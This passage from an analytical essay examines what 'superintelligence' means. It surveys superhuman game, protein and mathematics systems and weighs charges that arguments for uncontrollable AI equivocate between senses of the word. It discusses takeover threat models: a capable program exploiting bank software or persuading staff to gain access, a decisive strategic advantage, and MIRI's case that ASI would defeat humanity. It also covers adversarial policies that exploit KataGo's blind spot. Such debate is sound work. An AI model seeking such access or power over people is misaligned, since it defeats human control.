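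Working memory raises the same difficulty. People can hold only about four or five items in mind, and Bostrom thought that a machine with room for more might grasp complicated relationships directly. Grace replied that people already use paper to help with this. Another participant suggested that human working memory might be small because comparing items takes a lot of computation. Five items have 120 possible orders and nine have 362,880, so a mind that checked every order would have to do about 3,000 times as much work. A computer might be able to do that work even if a brain could not, and it would then have an insight that no person could have unaided, purely because of its hardware.

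A difference of degree can therefore matter in practice as much as a difference of kind. A treatment that people could discover in 700 years doesn't help a patient who needs it this year. But a difference of degree doesn't support the further claim that we could never understand or check what such a system does.

### Can each form produce the others?

Bostrom thought the differences between the forms would matter less in the long run. He distinguished a system's direct reach, meaning what it can do as it is, from its indirect reach, which includes what it could do with technology it might eventually develop. He argued that any of the three forms could in time create the other two, so their indirect reach is equal.

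Bostrom accepted that present-day humanity has the same indirect reach as the three forms of superintelligence if it can eventually build any one of them. Systems with equal indirect reach can therefore differ in how soon they get there. He added that any of the three forms could create the others faster than humans could create the first, which is plausible but depends on engineering.

The difficulties vary with the route. A fast mind that wants a million copies of itself needs computers to run them on. A group that wants to think faster needs someone to manufacture better chips. To produce a quality superintelligence, either would have to discover a better kind of mind, and if Deutsch is right, no better kind exists. Even if one does, finding it might require insight that ordinary minds lack, however many of them work on the problem. Each route also requires that the system or its owners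 want to take it and that nobody stops them.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) skips these conditions. It argues that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing because an AGI could achieve all three forms, and that the debate over how fast one would follow the other "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions", meaning a sudden jump. But being able to become something isn't the same as being it. Anna, the historian with the doctorate, could go to medical school, but she can't prescribe antibiotics until she has trained. Similarly, an AGI might need time to become superintelligent, and a definition can't settle how much.

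The claim about indirect reach is an important bridging premise. Evaluators can measure speed in hours and scale in numbers of copies, and enough of both might suffice for superintelligence in the thin sense. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that billions of human-level systems, each running at many times human speed, would amount to ASI. Yet such a system would do more of the kind of work that people already do.

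Much of the alarm about superintelligence comes from the quality of its thinking, which might produce plans nobody could foresee or arguments nobody could answer. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that qualitative advantages were harder to predict than gains in speed and memory but might matter more. In 2014 he suggested that some problems in strategy and science might defeat any number of ordinary minds, because nobody can split these problems into parts and check each part separately. But he defined quality only as being "vastly qualitatively smarter", which is nearly circular. Someone who has measured a system's speed and counted its copies still has to show that it can solve such problems or build something that can.

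## What narrow superhuman systems show

Machines have beaten the best people at single tasks since the 1990s, although none yet outperforms people at nearly everything. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, note that Bostrom also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which vastly surpass people in one field and can't work outside it. Their examples are the game-playing programs Deep Blue and AlphaZero. In the template's terms, such a program has a task list with only a few entries. Because these programs exist, we can measure how far ahead of people they are and see whether anyone still beats them.

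### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue lost 4–2 to the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996, and a stronger version beat him 3.5–2.5 in 1997. *Deep Blue*, a paper by its designers (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), describes the winning version as a 30-processor computer with 480 chips built only for chess. In its longer searches, the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second. It scored positions on about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. The designers spent most of the time between the matches improving this scoring, partly to fix weaknesses that Kasparov and another grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, had exposed.

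Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by one point in their six-game match in 1997, but Kasparov scored 6.5 points to its 5.5 over their two matches. The win showed that a machine could beat the best human player, but six games were too few to establish which was stronger. Deep Blue was also of little use for anything but chess. Its designers had built the scoring of positions into its chips, so they couldn't add a feature without making new chips, let alone teach Deep Blue another game.

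DeepMind's AlphaZero needed much less human knowledge. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) explain in *AlphaZero* that its developers gave it only the rules. A neural network began by playing random moves against itself, and after each game the system adjusted the network to make winning moves more likely. The trained network then guided a search so selective that AlphaZero examined only about 60,000 positions a second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined about 60 million. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

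The other 839 games were draws, so AlphaZero scored about 57%. Chess players convert such scores into Elo points. On this scale, a player who is *d* points stronger than an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 91%, while AlphaZero's 57% corresponds to a lead of only about 50. That was its lead over another program, and Silver and colleagues reported no match against a person.

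Engines have kept improving since then. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than Stockfish 18. The Computer Chess Index (2026) puts the January 2026 version of Stockfish between about 350 and 520 points above the version of November 2016, depending on which of its ratings we use. These ratings come from games between engines, so they don't measure how far engines are ahead of people. Games against people on equal terms wouldn't measure this well either, because an engine that wins every game could be 800 points stronger or 1,500.

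### Chess with missing pieces

A handicap makes the gap between chess programs and human players easier to measure. Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project that builds free chess software on AlphaZero's principles, and some of its programs start the game with pieces missing. An extra knight is normally enough to decide a game between two strong players of equal skill.

According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the grandmaster David Navara played an ordinary Leela network that was missing one knight in March 2024, and won six games, lost two and drew two. In December, Awonder Liang, who had almost the same rating, played a network trained for this handicap, and won one game, lost six and drew seven. A contributor explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the project trains these networks by having Leela play a piece down against a network that imitates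 people, so Leela learns both how people play and how to play at a disadvantage.

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the project, reported further results in two forum threads, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) and *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Other results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). All the results in the table are for networks trained to play with a handicap.

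| Leela starts without | Human's time for the game | Opponent | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| a knight | mostly a few minutes | Awonder Liang | 9.5–4.5 |
| a knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world | 8.5–0.5 |
| a knight | 60 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Joel Benjamin | 3.5–4.5 |
| a rook | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | grandmasters in the world top 50 | 44.5–14.5 |
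| a rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 club players and masters | 22–9 |
| its queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to win the last of these challenges, in which grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at that speed. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, lost 14–2 at knight odds and 9.5–4.5 at rook odds.

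People did much better against Leela when they had more time. Benjamin, who had advised the Deep Blue team in 1997, narrowly won his match even though his rating was far below Caruana's. Leela usually took a second or two per move, however long its opponent had. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that people playing at rook odds gain about 600 Elo points when they play 90-minute games instead of three-minute games. In the longer games, the project expects an even match between Leela without a rook and an international master rated about 2400, or between Leela without a knight and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600.

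These results show that enough skill can make up for a large material disadvantage, but how large depends on the opponent's mistakes as well as on Leela's strength. Against a perfect player, Leela would lose from any of these starting positions. It wins by keeping the game complicated until the person makes a mistake, which happens sooner when the person is in a hurry. In Jerusalem, where the human players had 90 minutes, nobody who played with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, beat Leela at rook odds, and some players lost with 90–92%.

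The rules of chess also protect the weaker side in ways that real life doesn't. Leela always gets its next turn and can see the whole board, and its opponent can't add pieces or switch it off.

### Go, and opponents trained to beat it

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of his generation, by four games to one in 2016. It had learned from records of human games and then from playing itself. *Beyond the Board* (2024) calls it the first superhuman Go program and describes KataGo, a later free program, as even stronger. The gap between Go programs and the best humans may be smaller than these descriptions suggest. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's leading professional, beat KataGo by two games to one with a head start of only two stones.

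Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat the Go program KataGo. The opponent played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions a move.

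Even amateurs could beat the opponent trained to defeat KataGo. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring, because KataGo did not respond to the threat in time. A human expert learned this method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Amateurs beat the trained opponent, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so the results form a circle like the one among the box-opening strategies earlier.

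Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs, and new opponents overcame all of them:

- KataGo's developer had already added positions based on the trick to its training. The repaired program never lost to the original opponent, but a retrained one beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games. Another beat the May 2024 version in 56%, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move.
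- Tseng and colleagues put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds of training, in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The last attacker still won 42% of games against the final defender at that same high level of search. A newly trained attacker won 81% at a lower level, having used less than 5% of the defender's training compute.
- They also built a Go program around a different kind of neural network. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, rates it just short of superhuman, and the ring trick worked against it too.

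The repairs did help. *Beyond the Board* reports that new attacks took more computing power to find than attacks on the unrepaired KataGo. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, the attacker that won 81% of its games won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions.

Whether KataGo is superhuman depends on the task. It is superhuman at beating professionals who play normal Go, but worse than a competent amateur at avoiding defeat by anyone who has prepared specially for the match. Some people conclude that it isn't superhuman at all, a view expressed in the title of an online discussion, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Defining superhuman performance only as "better than humans at Go" doesn't distinguish between the two tasks.

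The second task matters more to anyone worried about systems that nobody could resist. Although KataGo was much stronger on average than the best players, a weak player who knew its flaws could beat it. But the attackers could practise for as long as they liked against a copy that didn't change. People facing a hostile system might have no copy to practise against and only one chance to succeed.

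### Poker and Diplomacy

Unlike chess and Go, poker involves hidden cards and bluffing. In January 2017, Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading professionals. It worked out a strategy for a simplified version of the game by playing against itself, then refined that strategy during each hand. Overnight, it filled gaps in its strategy that the professionals had probed during the day. It won by an average of 0.147 big blinds (a compulsory bet) a hand, or $14.70 with a $100 big blind.

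Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm announced in 2019, played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against five professionals at a time and won an average of about $4.80 a hand at the same stakes. That is a good profit for a poker player, but a player no better than its opponents would do at least as well by luck about 3% of the time.

Margins in poker are small because the cards decide so many hands. A chess engine can win nearly every game against a master, while a superhuman poker program will often lose an evening's play to an expert. Libratus also had a theoretical basis that KataGo lacked. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, some strategy won't lose on average to any opponent, however well prepared, and Libratus tried to approximate it. Wang and colleagues note that an idealised form of self-play would also reach such a strategy, but real training can stop well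 short of it. The theory gives no such guarantee with six players, so the case for calling Pluribus superhuman rests on its results.

The board game Diplomacy adds negotiation. Seven players make private promises, which they can break when they all reveal their moves at the same time. Meta's Cicero combined a planning program with a language model that wrote its messages. In 2022 Meta entered it anonymously in an online league, where it played 40 games against 82 people. It scored about 26% on average, roughly double its opponents' average, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game.

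Cicero's ranking in the top tenth of an online league was a strong result, but it didn't establish that Cicero was better than the best players. It is closer to Morris and colleagues' Expert level than to their Superhuman one. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan, Feng Gu and colleagues found that Cicero consistently outplayed people in two dozen games but was poor at deceiving and persuading them. It owed its success mainly to strategy, so its victories are weak evidence of skill at negotiation.

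### Protein folding

AlphaFold was tested against laboratory results rather than human opponents. In a contest called CASP, held every two years, researchers predict the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences, and the organisers compare the predictions with shapes that laboratories had worked out but not yet published. At CASP14 in 2020, the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, which is roughly the percentage of a protein's building blocks that it put in the right place. Its typical error was about the width of an atom, and the next best method's was nearly three times as large.

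Morris and colleagues call AlphaFold superhuman, but the competitors it beat were other research teams using their own software. Nobody can work out the shape of a typical protein just by thinking about it, so a comparison with unaided people would have been meaningless. Laboratory results set the standard of accuracy, which AlphaFold came close to but did not surpass. It took hours or less, while laboratory work on a single protein can take years.

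DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out through laboratory experiments over half a century. Its success shows that computation can replace many experiments once people have done enough of them, but not that a machine could have predicted the structures without the earlier experiments.

### How much room there is above people

Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is a misleading example. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* repeats their view that there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which people's limitations allow AI to "blow past human performance" as it does in chess. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan distinguishes three kinds of limit on human performance: computational limits in chess, intrinsic limits in writing and limits of knowledge in medical research. More computing power will improve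 chess play but won't provide the results of drug trials that haven't been run.

How far machines can outperform people varies even among purely computational tasks. Computers have a smaller lead over people in chess than in multiplication. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, suggests this is because human brains are fairly good at recognising the strategic patterns in chess, while multiplication requires only long, exact calculation. By this reasoning, machines should have less room to outperform people in most office work than in chess, because office work relies even more on judgement and less on calculation.

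The weakness of this argument is that we often can't tell in advance what kind of limit a task has. Before 2020, predicting protein shapes seemed to be limited by missing knowledge, and researchers usually responded by running another experiment. But the published structures already contained enough information for a good enough program to predict most of the others. Medical research may include more problems like this, and we have no reliable way to identify them before a machine solves them.

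"Relatively few" also depends on how we count, because a single task can matter more than a thousand others. If AI research left as much room for superhuman performance as chess does, it would hardly matter that writing condolence letters left less.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test because people thought it required insight and because the systems that now do it were not built only for mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified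 it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, so on this problem Alpöge and Claude outperformed an entire field, a harder baseline than any grandmaster. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". We can't tell from this whether Claude would have found the proof without a mathematician's guidance, or how much a less able mathematician would have slowed it down.

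The original proof was too long for anyone to read comfortably. At five seconds a line, its 17 million lines would take almost 12 years of full-time work. Five days later, a version with only 76,000 lines appeared, which would take less than three weeks at the same speed. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, describes checking both versions by computer. A proof that is far too long for people when a machine first finds it may later be shortened to a readable length.

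OpenAI's results involved less human guidance and many more problems. On October 6, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. People chose the problems and wrote the prompts, but they didn't steer the work as Alpöge did. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, but readers have to check the rest themselves (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, November 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, October 2026).

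The model made progress on 372 of the 4,000 problems, or about 9%. Whether that is superhuman depends on how mathematicians would have done on the same problems in the same time. Experts have tried and failed for generations to solve some open problems, but others remain open because hardly anyone has tried them. Still, few mathematicians make progress on 372 open problems in a career. If the definition limits time, the model is far ahead of any one person.

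Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics is like chess because its rules are exact, a computer can often check the answer, and a system can practise without waiting for the outside world. That is true, so these results show little about how much room there is to outperform humans in management or law. But the tasks with a lot of room now include one of the most respected kinds of intellectual work, which physicists, engineers and cryptographers all depend on. It may still be true that few real tasks are like chess, but chess is no longer the obvious exception it was when they made that claim.

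### Does superiority transfer?

Deep Blue's chess ability did not transfer to other tasks. AlphaZero's learning method worked for three games, but it needed separate training for each, which took about nine hours for chess, 12 hours for the Japanese game shogi and 13 days for Go. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that AI systems that master a skill often fail when the task changes slightly, as it does when one side starts a chess game without a knight. The ordinary Leela network that lost to Navara was already far stronger than any person at normal chess, but Leela needed special training to win from a knight down.

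General-purpose models do better, since one model can prove theorems, write software and answer letters, but their abilities are still uneven. In the month when Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, Claude Fable 5.2 failed to match a paid freelancer on nearly 59% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Many of those projects would be routine for an experienced designer or video editor.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to continue combining superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They call this "strange" intelligence, in contrast to "familiar" human intelligence, while other writers call it a jagged profile. Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence as success at achieving goals in a range of environments, but they don't give a formula. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that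 neither a strange failure at one task nor success at one task, such as an IQ test, shows whether a system has general intelligence. They point out that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people are unintelligent.

This seems right as a rule for judging intelligence, and it explains how KataGo can be excellent at Go and still miss a danger that an amateur would see. It is less reassuring as a rule for judging whether a system is safe to rely on, or possible to resist. Optical illusions do us little harm because few of our enemies can exploit them, but KataGo loses nearly every game against an opponent who can exploit its blind spot.

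Chilson and Schwitzgebel also reject a single scale of intelligence, because there is no unique way to weight different abilities. Suppose one system scores 9 in mathematics and 3 in vision, and another scores 5 and 6. Neither is simply more intelligent, since the first has the higher average if both abilities count equally (6 to 5.5), but the second does if vision counts double (about 5.7 to 5).

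However, a third system that scores 10 and 7 is ahead of both, whatever the weights. Good's definition requires a machine to be ahead of people in this way across every intellectual activity, so it doesn't need a single scale. Definitions that allow a few exceptions need only a rule for how many are too many. The case against the scale is therefore a good reason to distrust phrases such as "twice as intelligent as a person", but it doesn't make superintelligence in the thin sense incoherent.

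Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI is unlikely to surpass people at every task. They expect people to keep some advantages for as long as human minds are built differently from AI. That doesn't follow from jaggedness alone, because a system can be very uneven and still be better than people at its worst task. Suppose people score 10 on every task and an AI's scores range from 2 to 50, so the AI is behind on some tasks. If all its scores then rise sixfold, they range from 12 to 300, and it is ahead on every task while being as uneven as before. Whether an AI's weakest abilities will improve that much is an empirical question, and we can't answer it by looking at its strongest ones.

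The lack of a scale is a bigger problem for predictions of growth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that an exponential curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis, and intelligence can't be that quantity if it can't be ordered from less to more. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion has to name something else that grows, such as the speed at which AI systems make discoveries in AI research.

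## The charge of equivocation, premise by premise

Machines now outperform the best people at chess, at predicting protein shapes and on some of the hardest problems in mathematics. None of this shows that a machine will improve without limit or that nobody could stop it. Critics suspect that many arguments about superintelligence get from one to the other by changing the meaning of the word along the way. The suspect argument has three steps:

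1. AI companies will probably build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence would grow without limit, and nobody could resist it.
3. Therefore AI companies will probably build something that grows without limit and that nobody could resist.

The evidence for the first step is usually about performance on tasks, such as rising scores on tests of office work or research. It supports that step only if "superintelligence" is used in the thin sense, to mean a system that outperforms people at most tasks. The second step sounds obvious only to someone who already has the thick sense in mind.

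If we use the thin sense throughout, the second step becomes the claim that any system that outperforms people at most tasks would grow without limit and overpower everyone. That may be true, but it needs an argument. If we use the thick sense throughout, the second step is true by definition, but the first step becomes the prediction that companies will build something unstoppable, and test scores alone can't support that.

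A defender can repair the argument by keeping the thin sense and adding two bridging premises:

- A system that outperforms people at most tasks would lead to better and better systems, with no limit near the human level.
- A system that had pulled that far ahead would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

The conclusion now follows, but it deserves less confidence. Suppose someone is 90% sure of the first step and gives each of the two bridging premises a 50% chance, assuming everything before it is true. This argument then supports the conclusion with a probability of only 22.5%, whereas someone who equivocates would still be 90% sure of it.

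A text that reaches the alarming conclusion can therefore deserve one of three verdicts:

- It commits a fallacy if the word changes meaning and no premise connects the two senses.
- It has an unsupported premise if the writer states the connection but gives no good reason to believe it.
- It has a supported premise if the writer gives real evidence or argument for the connection, even if a reader may still find it too weak.

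We can tell these apart by replacing "superintelligence" with its thin definition wherever it appears and then checking what reasons the writer gives for each step.

### Intelligence or power

Narayanan and Kapoor judge superintelligence to be incoherent or impossible, depending on what the term means. If it means being far above people on a single scale of intelligence that also ranks species, they think it is incoherent because no such scale exists. If it means being more intelligent than people who have AI to help them, they think it won't happen. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that people can "subsume other intelligences" into their own.

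The AI Futures Project answers the charge of incoherence with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a person. A jumbo jet is larger than a person, even though size, like intelligence, has no single scale. A snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person in one way and smaller in another, and a person standing on a train is taller than the train. Alexander and his co-authors write that Mozart was likewise certainly smarter than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say whether he was smarter than Einstein.

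The task-based definition is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent, because a system that is far ahead on every task is ahead however we weight the tasks. But we can't infer from this lead whether people could control the system, just as we can't infer from a jumbo jet's size whether anyone can ground it. Mozart's power over a tree shrew came partly from his larger body and from having a box to hold it, rather than from his intelligence alone.

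A task-based definition can also avoid the impossibility by comparing the system with people working without its help. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a kind of superiority is possible, since they write that modern humans are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with people who lived before technology. But they think power matters, not whether AI's capabilities are superhuman, and that the foundational literature on AI risk has been imprecise about "intelligence".

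Narayanan and Kapoor therefore restate the worry without the word. In their version, AI's capabilities keep increasing, this gives AI systems more power, and people lose control as a result. Since they don't expect capabilities to stop increasing, they think people must prevent either the step from capability to power or the step from power to loss of control. In their account, believers in superintelligence are pessimistic about preventing the first step and try to prevent the second through alignment, which means getting powerful systems to act in people's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, using methods such as giving a program only the access it needs and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety limit.

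Suppose a company runs two copies of one program. The first is on a computer with no network connection, and the second has the passwords to a bank's payment system. They would get the same score on any test of ability, but the second has far more power.

Capability and access aren't independent, however. A capable enough program might find a flaw in the bank's software or persuade an employee to let it in. People may also grant it access willingly. *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, argues that people build AI because they want it to change the world, so they give it the access it needs.

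In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish describes the superintelligence view as treating more capable models as "essentially synonymous or inevitably leading to" more powerful ones. These would be different mistakes. Treating capability and power as synonyms is equivocation, but the claim that capability inevitably leads to power is an ambitious bridging premise.

Narayanan and Kapoor have therefore done more to identify the missing premise than to prove a fallacy. An argument for loss of control remains when they remove the ambiguous word, and people can dispute whether AI's power will grow with its capability without first agreeing on what intelligence is.

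### What is supposed to grow

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, makes a more detailed accusation. It finds three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book:

- the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do
- a quantity on a single scale, rather like IQ, that measures general mental effectiveness
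- skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends

According to the *Critique*, Bostrom needs a different conception at each stage of the argument. The table shows how likely the *Critique* judges four outcomes to be under each conception. The *Critique* calls these judgements vague and subjective.

| Outcome | Human cognitive tasks | Single scale | Prediction and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
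| A quick rise far above human level | highly unlikely | likely | unclear |
| All six "superpowers" | highly likely | highly unlikely | highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | highly unlikely | unclear | likely |
| Goals that never change | unlikely | unclear | likely |

"Superpowers" is Bostrom's name for skill at improving intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. The four outcomes are not all likely in any one column, so if the table is right, the whole argument fails under any single conception. Müller and Cannon have closely examined a separate difficulty, which arises from the two rows about goals.

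On the quick rise, Bostrom argues, like Good, that a machine that outperforms people at cognitive tasks would also be better at designing AI. The *Critique* accepts that this follows if intelligence means ability at tasks. But Bostrom gets exponential growth by making the rate of improvement depend on the current level of intelligence, and if intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, there is no single quantity to use as that level.

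A commenter on the essay replied that an AI could improve several variables at once. This is mathematically sound. Suppose an AI's coding skill rises each year by half its experimental skill, and its experimental skill rises by half its coding skill. If both start at 1, both reach 1.5 after a year and about 58 after ten years, which is exponential growth without any single quantity called intelligence. But if experimental skill stays at 1, perhaps because laboratories are slow, coding skill rises by only 0.5 a year and reaches 6 after ten years.

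The *Critique* therefore shows that Bostrom's equation simplifies too much, but not that the growth argument depends on an equivocation. Bostrom can keep the task-based conception if the skills needed for AI research reinforce one another strongly enough. This condition is another bridging premise, which AI researchers can investigate.

The row about superpowers supports Bostrom more than the *Critique* acknowledges. That row lists them all as "highly likely" under the task-based conception, which is the closest to Bostrom's definition. This is to be expected, because strategy and hacking are among the cognitive tasks people do. But the rating doesn't show that the best strategist would win.

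### Superhuman and more than human

The philosopher Shannon Vallor also thinks that definitions by performance change the subject. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), Vallor describes challenging Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns that people may lose control of superhuman AI. Vallor asked how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Vallor argues that superhuman speed or accuracy is very different from being more than human, and that calling machines "superhuman" hides what we care about in people.

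Definitions based on economic work are especially open to this objection. For example, a machine could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter without being any good at comforting a friend or deciding when to break a promise.

The equivocation that Vallor identifies leads to a conclusion about worth. A forklift is superhuman at lifting, but nobody infers that it is a higher kind of being than the warehouse staff. Someone who hears that an AI is superhuman at office work may well infer that it is a higher kind of being than people. Vallor is right to object, because no list of tasks can show that a machine matters more than a person.

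The objection has much less force against arguments about danger. Chess programs have no empathy or self-reflection, and they still beat every human player. If a task requires empathy or moral judgement, a machine that can't supply or imitate them will do badly, and a good list of tasks will reveal the weakness. Vallor shares Bengio's concern about building powerful, unreliable AI into infrastructure and defence, but thinks one can argue for controlling it without using the word "superhuman".

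### What a definition can leave out

The best defence against the charge of equivocation is that a definition doesn't have to include the consequences of what it defines. Meteorologists call a tropical storm in the Atlantic a hurricane when its sustained winds reach 74 miles an hour, whether or not it causes flooding. Someone who says that a hurricane is coming and the town will flood hasn't committed a fallacy if they base the flood prediction on the tide, the coastline and the sea wall. Because the definition leaves out flooding, we can ask which hurricanes cause floods.

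Prominent believers in danger from AI do define superintelligence this way. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, requires a system to outperform all humans by a significant margin, or at least to perform as well as possible, in every cognitive domain. The second condition covers games like tic-tac-toe, where a perfect player can't beat a competent person. A superintelligence by this definition would not win every contest, so anyone who thinks it would win a struggle for control of the world has to argue that the struggle is more like chess than tic-tac-toe.

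Alexander also kept the step separate in a short argument on an earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. He starts with the creation of human-level AI, moves to AI far above that level, and then claims that such AI will eventually overpower humanity so completely that our existence depends on its goals. He gives no reason for this last claim in the list, but he states it as a separate premise instead of building it into the word "superintelligence".

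Skeptics can reply that most people never see the argument laid out like this. In a 2026 essay, the journalist Derek Thompson summarised the view that AI is heading toward superintelligence, "a powerful system that will have unprecedented and transformative effects on society". A reader who learns the word from this description has no reason to ask whether superintelligence would be powerful. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act go further. One of their definitions counts any system capable enough to disempower humanity as superintelligence.

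This can lead a reader to equivocate even when no single writer has. For example, a company might announce that it expects to build superintelligence soon, meaning software that outperforms its staff, while a newspaper describes superintelligence as something nobody could control. Someone who reads both may conclude that the company expects to build something uncontrollable, although neither made that argument. The skeptics are right that this happens easily, but that doesn't justify attributing the reader's mistake to Bostrom.

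### Three texts

Bostrom's book does well on this test. Even the *Critique*'s hostile summary puts the thin definition in one premise and the decisive strategic advantage in the next, and it finds the arguments for them in different chapters. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a map of the book's central argument, also has a separate premise about power. According to this premise, an early superintelligence would have the "cognitive and physical means" to bring everything on Earth under its control. Bostrom's definition covers only cognitive performance, so the physical means are a substantial addition, and the map traces this premise to a separate chapter.

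Bostrom argues at length for both premises that connect the thin sense to the thick one, so he doesn't equivocate between the two senses. The *Critique* does, however, give reasons to doubt his argument for the growth premise.

MIRI's essay is a harder case because its definition is ambiguous. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". Superior military capacity could mean planning campaigns better than any general, or it could mean having a stronger army. The first is a weaker requirement. The second comes close to including the decisive advantage in the definition, and MIRI would then need much more evidence for its claim that human-level AI would probably lead quickly to ASI.

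However, MIRI argues separately from the definition that ASI would be able to destroy us. It asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, which would do about 200 years of scientific work every week. MIRI expects such a nation to defeat us for the same reason a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

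The margin has changed here without enough explanation. A system that did everything twice as well and twice as fast as the best people would "substantially surpass" them, but it would fall far short of this supposed minimum. MIRI points out that transistors switch millions to billions of times faster than the connections between brain cells. We can't infer from this how fast a machine thinks, because one thought may take far more switching in a computer than in a brain. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is also less sweeping on the institute's website, where AI in Go and protein research soon ends up "surpassing" people, than in the copy posted to an online forum in August 2025, where it ends up "vastly surpassing" them.

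MIRI acknowledges that faster thinking doesn't speed up technology to the same degree, but argues that a fast mind would plan more carefully, run fewer tests and work with very small machines or microbes, which can carry out experiments quickly. These are real reasons, but they give weaker support to MIRI's conclusion that ASI would outpace people in technology "to the same degree" as AI has outpaced them on hundreds of benchmarks. A benchmark usually supplies the problem and the tools, and nobody is trying to stop the system from passing.

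It also compares the world to a large chessboard on which people will face a better player. This comparison has limits, because a better player can still lose if it starts with less. A grandmaster with an extra knight and enough time can beat the chess engine Leela, and an AI in a conflict with people might start with much less than they have. MIRI replies that real life offers many more ways to attack than chess does, which is true, but people would also have more ways to defend themselves.

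MIRI has therefore not committed the simple fallacy, since it explicitly argues that ASI would have a decisive advantage. But the jump from "substantially" to 10,000 times is an unsupported premise, and a reader who remembers only the word "ASI" could easily miss it. A LessWrong commenter on *The Problem* who accepts that AI is dangerous made a similar complaint, saying that its conclusions relied on very fast progress after AI reached human level and that some of the arguments for such progress were invalid.

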